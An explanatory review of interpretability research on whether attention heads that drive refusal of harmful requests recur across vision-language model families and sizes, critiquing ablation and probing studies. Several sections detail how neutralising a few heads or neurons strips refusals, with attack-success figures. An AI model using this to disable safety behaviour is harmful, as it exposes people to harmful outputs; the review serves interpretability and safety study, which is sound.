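# Do safety attention heads recur across vision-language model families and sizes?

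## What a safety head is and what it would mean for one to recur

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Developers train most VLMs to decline harmful requests. Several research groups have reported that a few of the small components called attention heads account for much of a model's ability to recognise or refuse such requests. Researchers usually call these safety heads. Whether the safety heads of one model have counterparts in models of other families and sizes is an open question, since nobody appears to have run the same head-by-head test across many VLMs.

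An auditor can carry findings about safety heads from one model to the next only if the heads recur. Otherwise, every model needs its own investigation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about interpretability findings in general. Recurrence also matters for monitors that read a few heads to flag harmful requests, since a monitor fitted to one model's heads may be useless on another model.

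### From image and question to answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts each patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, or language backbone, then processes the converted patches and the question together as one sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this as

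$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector, $q$ the question, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the vectors for its tokens (words or pieces of words), $f$ the language backbone and $a$ the answer. The square brackets put one sequence after the other. To the backbone a patch is just another token.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines LLaVA-More, a VLM that joins the image encoder CLIP to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder divides each 336×336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14×14 pixels, so a ten-word question comes after several hundred image positions.

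VLMs differ in how much of the language model changes when vision is added. At one extreme, Lee and colleagues froze a finished text-only model with 743 billion parameters, GLM-5.2, and a vision encoder of about 400 million, and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. This leaves every attention head in the language model unchanged. It also works fairly well, with accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, of 56.8% with the image and 42.3% without it. They note that most current VLMs instead come from further training the encoder and the language model together.

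Both routes produce an adapted VLM, which adds vision to a finished language model. A natively multimodal VLM learns from images and text together from early in training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes joining finished parts as still a prevailing method, with a growing shift towards early integration in models such as Llama 4 and Gemini.

Papers differ on how early a model must learn vision to count as natively multimodal. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, reserve the word "native" for models that learn all modalities from scratch, with no pretrained language model or vision encoder. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) likewise excludes models that acquire vision through later alignment. Developers use the word more loosely. *InternVL3* (2025) describes its training as native multimodal pretraining, although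 the language component starts from the pretrained Qwen2.5 base model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, count the later InternVL3.5 among their six adapted models. They describe their other four models as "released as" natively multimodal, which doesn't establish how those models were trained.

A model's history matters most when comparing attention heads, because models that descend from the same pretrained language model can inherit heads from it. Such models form a lineage. A strictly native model has no text-only ancestor to inherit heads from.

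### What one attention head computes

The language backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers that process the sequence in turn. At each token position the network keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

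Each head has its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. From the residual-stream vectors $X$ it computes queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and combines them:

$$\mathrm{head}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

For each pair of positions, the product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well the query at one matches the key at the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the width of the head's query and key vectors, keeps these scores in a moderate range. The mask $M$ rules out later positions, and the softmax turns the remaining scores at each position into weights that add up to one. The result $r_i$ at position $i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors. Because the image comes before the question in a model like LLaVA-More, a head can carry information from the image patches to the words of the question but not the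 reverse.

The results then go back into the residual stream. Programmers usually stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix $W_O^h$ and adding up the contributions. With $m_i$ for what the feed-forward block adds, one layer changes the stream at position $i$ by

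$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{old}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h} + m_i$$

Because the heads' terms are summed, a researcher can remove one head's term without changing those of the other heads in the layer, which makes head-by-head experiments possible. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so a head's number within its layer is only a label.

### Refusal and the tests that single out a head

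A refusal is a response that declines a request. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it answers. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a quick way to detect refusals, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the response is harmful or coherent, so many studies add a second model as judge. Recognising harm and refusing it are also separable, and a head could contribute to either. *Minionese* (2026) reviews an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that located a signal for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a different one for refusal at the tokens after it. Under some attacks, the harmfulness signal stayed in place while the refusal disappeared.

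Much of what researchers know about refusal concerns directions in the residual stream rather than heads. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each set at a given layer and position, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

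In each of the 13 text-only models tested, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, one such refusal direction had a large effect. Erasing it lowered refusal rates on harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga when the direction was added.

The single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). Pushing a model along any of the 11 still raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusal. Finding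 a refusal direction in every model would also not show that every model has safety heads, because many heads and feed-forward blocks can write to the same direction.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. If a probe on one head's output separates harmful from harmless requests, that output contains information that distinguishes them. Li and colleagues warn that a probe trained on harmful and safe labels may learn topics, such as weapons, rather than safety, so they labelled each request by whether the model had refused it. Even an accurate probe shows only a correlation. Lee and colleagues could separate object patches from background with a linear probe on the projector's output, which is computed before the backbone runs. The backbone's 78 layers then improved the separation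 by at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A probe on any of those layers would therefore have scored very well, even though the separation was already present in the layers' input.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component and measuring how the output changes. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero. The rest of the network may never have received that value in training, in which case the damage comes more from the unfamiliar input than from the loss of the component. Mean ablation instead substitutes the average activation over a set of other inputs, and resampling substitutes the activation from one other input. Rai and colleagues explain that the average can fail too, because if the normal activations lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no real activation falls. An ablation that lowers the refusal rate shows that the component was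 necessary to some degree. An ablation that changes little is harder to interpret, because other components tend to take over, which is called self-repair.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy. The researcher runs both and stores the activations, then reruns the Italy prompt with one component's activation taken from the France run. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component's activation is at least partly sufficient to produce the answer. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component was necessary. For safety, the pair would be a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one, and the researcher would measure how far the output moves towards refusal.

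A safety head is a head that a stated test links to recognising or refusing harmful requests, so the test is part of the definition. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) uses a removal test to identify safety heads in the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B, but a probe might rank other heads first in the same model. By contrast, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by a fixed behaviour on repeated random tokens, which anyone can check in any language model. Safety heads have no such agreed test, so a disagreement between two studies may come from the tests rather than the models.

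### Universality, strong and weak

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks end up with similar internal parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it in *Zoom In* as a deliberately speculative claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out some computation. Their evidence came from image classifiers. They found units that respond to curves in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but called this evidence anecdotal. If the strongest form of the claim were true, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

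Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Under the strong form, any two models with similar training develop identical features and circuits. Under the weak form, models share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

They tested both forms on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for instance to work out which single rearrangement of five objects has the same effect as two rearrangements in a row. When they took the networks apart, they found that all of them used the same general method of translating each element into a matrix, multiplying the matrices and reading off the result. Several families of matrices work for a given group, and the families a network used, their number and the order in which it learned them varied with the random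 seed that set its starting weights. This variation favours the weak form. The setting is very different from a VLM refusing a request, but it is an unusually clean test because the researchers knew the full set of possible solutions in advance. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, also claimed only the weak form, for heads in language models that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday".

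*What, Where, and How* (2026) argues that "are circuits universal?" combines several questions. It compared two code models on two programming languages and found that they developed circuits for largely the same concepts, but that the layers handling those concepts and the way the circuits built up across layers differed between the models. The study covers only two models, and its design cannot show which difference in training was responsible. Still, separating these questions is useful for safety heads, because people use "generalise" for at least five different claims.

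### Five claims about safety heads

1. Presence: every VLM that refuses harmful requests has some safety heads.
2. Share: safety heads make up a similar fraction of all heads in each model.
3. Depth: they sit at a similar relative depth, that is, the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 32 of 64 both have a relative depth of 0.5.
4. Mechanism: they do the same job by the same steps, for example by carrying the same kind of information from the same part of the prompt to the point where the answer begins.
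5. Address: the same layer and head number matters in two models.

The presence claim is easy to support by accident, because ranking heads by importance produces a top 20 for every model and every behaviour. Those 20 heads are evidence for the claim only if removing them has a far larger effect than removing 20 random heads from the same layers. The share claim has a similar problem, because a researcher who always keeps the top 5% of heads will find that safety heads make up 5% of every model. Shares are comparable across models only if the cut-off is a fixed effect size.

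Heads identified as safety heads may sit at similar depths in different models for reasons unrelated to safety. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of heads that matter for nearly every task. They occur in all the Llama models it covers and in two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer, and removing them makes the text repetitive or broken. A model that produces broken text also fails to refuse, so a removal test without a control on harmless tasks could wrongly identify these heads as safety heads across models and make safety heads look universal.

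Of the five, mechanism comes closest to what Olah and colleagues had in mind, and it takes the most work to establish. Rankings are not enough; it requires patching experiments that trace information from head to head in more than one model. Weak universality would be satisfied if the models shared the general plan but differed in the number of heads that carry it out.

The address claim makes sense only within a lineage. Swapping heads 7 and 20 in a layer, along with their matrices, does not change the sum that the layer writes to the residual stream, so the model behaves identically. Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which head number ends up with which function. If two separately trained models both had a safety head numbered 7 in layer 12, the matching head number would be a coincidence, but the matching layer might not be, since layers run in a fixed order and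 cannot be swapped freely. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams with the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. It compares heads by what they attend to and write, which does not depend on their numbers.

The all-purpose heads in the Llama and Qwen models tend to be among the last-numbered heads of their layers, which doesn't fit this argument well. Common ancestry might explain the pattern for some of the Llama models, but it is unlikely to explain it across the two families. These heads have little to do with refusal specifically, so researchers who find a matching head number across families should check whether it belongs to one of them before calling it a safety head.

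Head numbers do carry over within a lineage, because further training starts from the parent's weights. In Lee and colleagues' frozen GLM-5.2, the heads are the same as the parent's and process a text-only request exactly as before. InternVL3's developers trained its language component further, so its heads may or may not have kept the functions of the heads with the same numbers in Qwen2.5, which an experiment can determine. A match in head numbers between parent and child is therefore evidence of inheritance and doesn't show what a new family of models would learn by itself.

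### How much overlap chance alone produces

To judge such a match one needs to know how many heads two lists would share by luck. Suppose each list names $k$ heads out of the same $N$. Any head on the first list has a probability of $k/N$ of being on a random second list, and the first list has $k$ heads, so the expected overlap is

$$k \times \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all, two random lists of 32 heads would share $32^2/1{,}024 = 1$ head on average. About 36% of such pairs would share none, and fewer than 2% would share four or more. In a model with 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in all, two random lists of 58 heads, each about 5% of the total, would share $58^2/1{,}152 \approx 2.9$ on average, and an overlap of six would be within two standard deviations of that average.

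The formula assumes that every head in the pool is equally likely to make the list, which can be misleading. Suppose two related models both have all their safety heads in the same eight layers. The pool is then 256 heads rather than 1,024, and two lists of 32 would share about four heads by chance, even if the heads' positions within those layers were unrelated. Those four shared heads would look like a striking match if the pool were taken to be the whole model.

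*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) avoids this by restricting the pool. For each of three VLMs, it ranks the heads inside a narrow window of layers, once with the evidence of harm in text and once with it in an image, and compares the two top-20 lists. The lists shared 14, 16 and 12 heads, compared with about 1.2, 2.7 and 4.2 expected by chance. The chance figures for the first and third models are $20^2/320$ and $20^2/96$, where the denominator is the number of heads in the window. The figure for the second model is adjusted because its text and image windows each cover four layers but have only three in common.

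Each of those lists comes from a single model, so they compare text with images rather than one VLM with another. They do show that overlap has a practical upper limit as well as a lower one. When the ranking was repeated on two random halves of the data, the third model's lists shared only 11 heads for text and 10 for images. The 12 heads shared between its text and image lists are therefore about as much agreement as the ranking can detect in that model, and a comparison between two VLMs would have to allow for the same noise.

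## Safety heads found by removing heads, from Llama 2 to LLaVA

The search for safety heads began in text-only models. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Zhou, Yu and colleagues neutralised individual heads in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, and measured how much each change disturbed the models' refusals. Both models are derived from Llama 2 7B and have 32 layers of 32 heads each. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* later applied a version of this measure to three VLMs. Two of these also have a Llama 2 backbone, so most of this evidence comes from models derived from Llama 2.

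### Two ways to neutralise a head

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the zeroing of single heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Zhou and colleagues used a close equivalent, which they call scaling contribution, that multiplies the head's value matrix $W_V$ by a tiny number. The head still attends to the same tokens but writes almost nothing to the residual stream.

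Their other method, undifferentiated attention, multiplies $W_Q$ or $W_K$ by the tiny number instead. The head's query-key scores all shrink towards zero, and the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. At position $i$, each visible position $j$ gets the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \qquad (j \le i)$$

The head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a plain average over all the tokens so far. At the end of a 20-token request, the one word that makes the request harmful gets a weight of 1/20, the same as every other token.

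### Scoring heads on one request

The Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, measures how much the model's output probabilities change when one head $h$ is neutralised. For a single harmful request $q$,

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\ \|\ p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the intact model and $\theta \setminus h$ the model without the head. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It has no direction, so a head whose loss turned a refusal into nonsense would score just as high as one whose loss turned it into an answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that a large change usually means a move towards answering, because aligned models refuse in very similar words.

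To check this, they neutralised the highest-scoring head for each request and let the model write up to 128 tokens. With undifferentiated attention, the average attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat on three sets of harmful requests rose from 4% to 64%. The change affected about 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. The researchers chose the head separately for each request, so these figures don't measure the effect of removing one fixed head.

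The prompt format also affects how often the model answers harmful requests. The 4% baseline comes from a bare template that marks the query and the answer. With Llama 2's official chat format and system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, and the altered model answered a little over 30% of them.

The researchers identified refusals by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. This is a crude measure, but they also counted highly repetitive text and responses of fewer than 32 tokens as failed attacks, so much of the broken output that ablation can cause lowers their attack success rate. But a long, fluent and irrelevant response would still count as a success.

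### Scoring heads on a whole dataset

A head that matters for one request may be irrelevant to the next. For a score that covers a set of requests $Q$, Zhou and colleagues stacked the final-layer activations into a matrix with one row per request and applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns ordered by prominence. They did this with and without the head and added up the angles between the leading patterns:

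$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{r} \arccos \sigma_r$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the cosine of the $r$-th principal angle, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of directions are. If neutralising the head does not change the patterns, every angle is zero.

Heads may also work in groups, which scoring them one at a time can miss. The researchers' search procedure, Sahara, starts with an empty group, tries adding each head in turn, keeps the one that gives the highest score and repeats. A search for five heads in Llama 2 scores about 5,000 of about nine trillion possible groups. It takes about 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full responses, but it can overlook two heads that matter only together.

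In Llama-2-7b-chat, neutralising the first head Sahara selected raised attack success by 63 percentage points on the request set MaliciousInstruct and by 58 on JailbreakBench. Neutralising three heads raised it by 72 and 68 points, but neutralising five raised it by only 66 and 63. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to nonsensical output.

They also neutralised each of the model's 1,024 heads individually and measured attack success each time. Most heads had a negligible effect, but a few had a large one, and the same heads stood out on both request sets. Head 26 in layer 2 had the largest effect. For single heads, this test is better than a random-head control because it shows the effect of every alternative. It makes Llama-2-7b-chat the best-supported case for the presence claim, at least under this way of neutralising heads. They report no matching test with random groups of three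 or five heads.

The evidence mostly suggests that head 26 in layer 2 is not one of the heads that matter for nearly every task, although *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* found such heads close to that layer. Neutralising safety heads lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's scores only slightly on five standard tests, including yes-or-no reading questions and school science. With undifferentiated attention, the model typically scored higher than after two established pruning methods.

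### Silencing a head has much less effect

Almost all of these effects come from undifferentiated attention. It raised attack success against Llama-2-7b-chat by an average of 68 points on MaliciousInstruct and 63 on JailbreakBench at the dataset level, across groups of one to five heads, compared with 2 and 0 points for scaling contribution.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by picking out the tokens that reveal harm, which an even average cannot do. They suggest that when a head outputs nothing, other components compensate, a form of self-repair. Another possible explanation is that a head with even attention weights still adds a vector to the residual stream, one it may rarely have produced in training. That vector could disrupt refusal in later layers even if the head normally has little to do with refusing. Activation patching could help separate the two explanations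 by replacing the head's output with its output on a matched harmless request, which later layers have at least learned to handle.

Two later studies that zeroed the outputs of heads also needed to remove many more of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, removed up to 200 heads from four text-only chat models. In their worked example, removing 50 heads turns a refusal into an answer. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, used an optimiser to choose which units to switch off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Switching off 8.89% of the heads, or about 91 of 1,024, raised attack success from 0.8% to 60.2% and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 10 points. Switching off 0.32% of its neurons raised attack success to 96.1% and lowered the MMLU score by about half as much.

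Zhenhong Zhou, the lead author of the 2024 study, also co-wrote *SafeSeek*, which criticises heuristic searches for heads as often unstable. *SafeSeek*'s results come from a different model than Llama 2, so they do not directly contradict the earlier study. But they make it doubtful that one or two heads account for most of the refusal behaviour in chat models generally.

The method also affects which heads a study finds. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the top ten heads under undifferentiated attention barely overlap with the top ten under scaling contribution, even though both rankings use the same dataset-level score.

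### Heads shared by two descendants of Llama 2

Zhou and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring heads of Llama-2-7b-chat with those of Vicuna on MaliciousInstruct. They report a "significant overlap" under both ways of neutralising heads, but they show it in a diagram and don't give a count in the text. Two random lists of ten out of 1,024 heads share 0.1 heads on average, and fewer than 1% of such pairs share two or more, so even a small overlap would beat chance. However, the average would rise to 0.8 if both lists came entirely from the same four layers, so a convincing overlap would be at least three or four heads.

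The overlap supports the claim that safety heads recur at the same positions, but only within one lineage. The simplest explanation is that the two chat models inherited these heads from the weights they both started from. In a second experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers put the attention parameters of the pretrained Llama 2 into the aligned chat model and left everything else in place. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the chat model, so safety training had apparently not needed to change the heads much. The heads may already have been picking out the relevant words, with other parts of the network learning to turn that information into a refusal.

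But the shared heads do not seem to matter equally in the two models. In Vicuna, undifferentiated attention raised attack success on MaliciousInstruct by an average of 11 points, and scaling contribution raised it by 13. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the increases were 68 and 2 points. If two models from the same parent respond so differently, finding the same head numbers in both is weak evidence that they refuse by the same mechanism.

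### Carrying the score over to vision-language models

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* adapts the dataset-level score to LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2-7B and Qwen-VL-7B. It uses only the most prominent pattern in the activations and adds a comparison with harmless inputs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect 100 harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of unsafe questions with accompanying images, that the model refused.
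2. Run the model on them, gather the final-layer activations and compute the first left singular vector $u$.
3. Neutralise one head with undifferentiated attention, run the model again and compute the new vector $u_h$.
4. Score the head by the angle between the two vectors, $R(h) = \arccos |u \cdot u_h|$, taking both to have length one.
5. Do this for every head and keep the $k$ heads with the largest angles.
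6. Repeat the ranking on 100 ordinary questions about photographs from COCO-VQA, and delete from the first list every head that is also on the second.

With $I_S$ for the list from harmful examples and $I_U$ for the list from ordinary ones, the safety-critical heads are

$$I = I_S \setminus I_U$$

In Zhou and colleagues' version, the activations have one row per example, so each entry of $u$ indicates how strongly one example shows the dominant pattern. If three examples show it equally, $u = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58)$. If neutralising a head makes the third example lose the pattern, the new vector $u_h$ is $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. The product $u \cdot u_h$ is then about 0.82, an angle of 35 degrees.

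The score can also miss a head that contributes the same signal to every refusal. If neutralising the head in this case changed the pattern in the same way for all three examples, their relative strengths would stay equal and the angle would be zero, so the head could get a low score.

Excluding heads that also matter for ordinary questions improves on the text-only study because it targets all-purpose heads directly. But the filter uses ranks rather than effect sizes. With $k = 10$, it excludes a head ranked tenth on both lists but keeps one ranked tenth on the harmful list and eleventh on the ordinary list, even though that head may matter as much for describing a photograph as for refusing a request.

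### The effect of removing five heads

The three intact VLMs refused few requests on MM-SafetyBench, with attack success rates of 98.9% (MiniGPT-v2), 97.9% (LLaVA-1.5) and 91.5% (Qwen-VL). The researchers therefore measured the effect of ablation only on requests that the model had refused, so the attack success rate before ablation was zero by selection. Neutralising the top five safety-critical heads raised it by 67% in MiniGPT-v2 and 59% in LLaVA-1.5. The reported average increase is 47%. If this average covers all three models, the increase in Qwen-VL must have been about 15%.

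| Model | Pretrained language model | Heads neutralised | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama 2 | 1 | 4% | 64% |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Llama 2 | 1 | 27% | 55% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | Llama 2 | 5 | 0% (by selection) | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama 2 | 5 | 0% (by selection) | 59% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Qwen | 5 | 0% (by selection) | about 15% (inferred) |

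The effect is thus weakest in Qwen-VL, the only model with a different ancestor. The method could be finding something particular to Llama 2. But Qwen-VL also refused more often than the other two models, so its refusals may have been more robust. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Selecting only refused requests could also inflate the measured effect. A model that answers 98% of harmful requests may be close to answering the remaining 2%, so almost any disturbance could make it answer them. Attack success on these requests starts at zero, so any change in it counts as a loss of safety. Neutralising five random heads from the same layers would show how much of the 59% or 67% comes from disturbance alone, but the study reports no such control.

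*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studies models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. It identified heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when the request is harmful. Removing these heads reduced refusal significantly more than removing random heads did. This supports the idea that some heads contribute more to refusal than others, but the selection rule depends on a reasoning section, which LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 lack.

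The VLM study also measures attack success by refusal keywords. Unless it filters out broken text, as Zhou and colleagues did, it would count a model that produces gibberish as having answered. Excluding the heads that matter for ordinary questions from the ablation makes gibberish less likely, but checking the model's answers to those questions after the ablation would be a more direct test. For VLMs, then, there is suggestive evidence of safety heads in two models and rather little in the third.

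### Early layers or middle layers

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* locates the safety-critical heads mainly in the early layers of all three VLMs, but harmful and harmless inputs separate most clearly in the middle layers, around layer 15 in MiniGPT-v2. The researchers infer that these models assess an input's safety before fully processing its meaning, and suggest this is one reason VLMs are easy to attack.

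Their own layer choices are less clear-cut. Their defence feeds information from a middle layer back into an earlier "safety layer", which is layer 13 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 and layer 17 in Qwen-VL. Each model has 32 layers, so the relative depths are 0.41 and 0.53. Each is the safety layer closest to the model's middle layer, so these depths indicate how late safety heads can occur, not where most of them are. In a fine-tuned copy of MiniGPT-v2, the chosen safety layer moved from 13 to 6, and the middle layer moved from 15 to 12. Because both changed, the shift does not prove that the safety heads moved, but it suggests that layer positions found in a parent model should be rechecked after further training.

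The score may favour early heads. A change in layer 2 passes through 30 more layers before the final activations, while a change in layer 25 passes through only a few, so an early head could produce a larger final shift regardless of its function. Comparing with ordinary questions only partly corrects for this.

Huang and colleagues used a different removal test on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They scored each head by how much of its output lies along the refusal direction, then removed the highest-scoring ones. Across 50 harmful prompts, heads 0 and 1 in layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 in layer 16 consistently ranked near the top, and most of the other critical heads were in the middle and upper layers. They note that Zhou and colleagues found the important heads in early layers instead. They saw trends similar to their own in Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2.

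Both findings could be correct. A head in layer 2 may detect a harmful word and pass that information to later layers without writing anything along the refusal direction. It would then score high on Ships and low on Huang and colleagues' measure. A head in layer 16 that writes directly to the refusal direction could show the reverse, particularly if other heads take over when it is disturbed. Any claim about the depth of safety heads therefore needs to specify which of these roles they play. So far, the evidence that they are early comes from one family of tests, mostly applied to descendants of Llama 2.

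### Size, share and lineage

Zhou and colleagues and *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* report head ablations only in models with about 7 billion parameters. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* also applies its defence to LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen2.5-VL, whose safety layers it gives as 20, 18 and 17 respectively, but it reports no head ablations for them. These results therefore don't show whether the effect of removing five heads changes with model size. A larger model with more heads might have more backups for each one, but neither study tests this.

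Neither study can address the share claim, because both use lists of fixed length. Zhou and colleagues compare the top ten heads, and the VLM study neutralises the top five. Zhou and colleagues also measured all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, so the heads above a fixed effect size could be counted, but only for that model.

The ablations in the two studies cover five models, four from the Llama 2 lineage and one, Qwen-VL, from the Qwen lineage. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 could have inherited their safety heads from Llama 2, in which case they are not independent evidence that such heads arise again in new models. The VLM study also doesn't report whether its safety-critical heads are the ones that Zhou and colleagues found in the text-only models. Comparing them would be easy, since the head numbers carry over, and would show whether adding vision leaves these heads in place.

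## Safety heads found by probing three 7B vision-language models

Researchers can also look for safety heads without removing any heads, by examining what each one computes. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for every attention head in three VLMs and concluded that safety heads "widely exist across different models". The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT4-llama2-7B, which is MiniGPT-4 with a Llama 2 backbone. Two of the three again descend from Llama 2, so the study covers the same two lineages as the ablations in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*.

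### One probe for every head

The harmful examples came from MM-SafetyBench. Each image contains an illustration with a harmful phrase typed below it. The accompanying text is usually harmless by itself, such as a request to list the steps of the activity named at the bottom of the image. MM-SafetyBench has no harmless examples, so Zheng and colleagues added some that another research group had generated with the same procedure. The combined set had 1,680 examples of each kind.

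For each head they recorded the output at the last position of the prompt, just before the model generates its first token. Because heads cannot look ahead, this is the one place in the prompt where a head can draw on the whole image and the whole request. If $a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at that position, the probe computes

$$g(a_l^h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot a_l^h}}$$

where $\theta$ contains one weight for each entry of the vector. Every head gets its own $\theta$. A result above 0.5 means that the probe classifies the request as harmful.

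Probes trained on 10% of the data and tested on the rest reached an accuracy above 80% for over half of the heads. Half of the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B would be 512, which is far too many for a specialised safety component. A more natural reading is that information about the harmful phrase is present throughout the network by the end of the prompt, and many heads carry it whatever their function.

### Cutting the training data to two examples

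To isolate the most telling heads, the researchers reduced the training data in steps from 10% of the dataset to 0.1%, which they describe as two training samples. A probe with a few hundred examples can combine many weak cues from a head's output. With one harmful and one harmless example, it can do little more than take the difference between them:

$$\theta \propto a_{\text{harmful}} - a_{\text{harmless}}$$

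This difference reflects everything that distinguishes the two examples, including the picture's subject and the phrase's length. The probe will work on thousands of other examples only if the contrast between the harmful and harmless sets outweighs all other variation in that head.

The number of heads above 80% fell rapidly as the training data shrank. A small group stayed above 80% even with two samples, and did so consistently in 20 independent runs. Zheng and colleagues reserve the term "safety heads" for this group. They select the heads as follows:

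1. Draw one harmful and one harmless example at random, and fit a probe for every head.
2. Measure each probe's accuracy on separate validation data, and repeat the experiment 20 times.
3. Take the $k$ heads with the highest accuracy and average their accuracies.
4. If the average exceeds a preset threshold, keep these $k$ heads. Otherwise, add another pair of examples and try again.

One or two pairs were enough for most datasets.

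This procedure is a reasonable way to build a detector, but it can't establish that safety heads exist in a given model. It always returns a top $k$, and it adds data until those heads pass. It would probably also return $k$ "outdoor heads" for a set of indoor and outdoor photographs. Training on two examples doesn't protect against misleading cues either. If the harmless images had a visual style that the harmful ones lacked, heads sensitive to style would also do well with two examples.

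The labels are also a problem, because about a third of the harmful examples in MM-SafetyBench fall under legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation or government decisions, which many models answer. In the main evaluation, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87% of the examples labelled harmful. The probes therefore learned a distinction that the model rarely acted on, so at best they identify heads that detect harm. Labelling requests by whether the model refused them, as Li and colleagues did, would avoid this.

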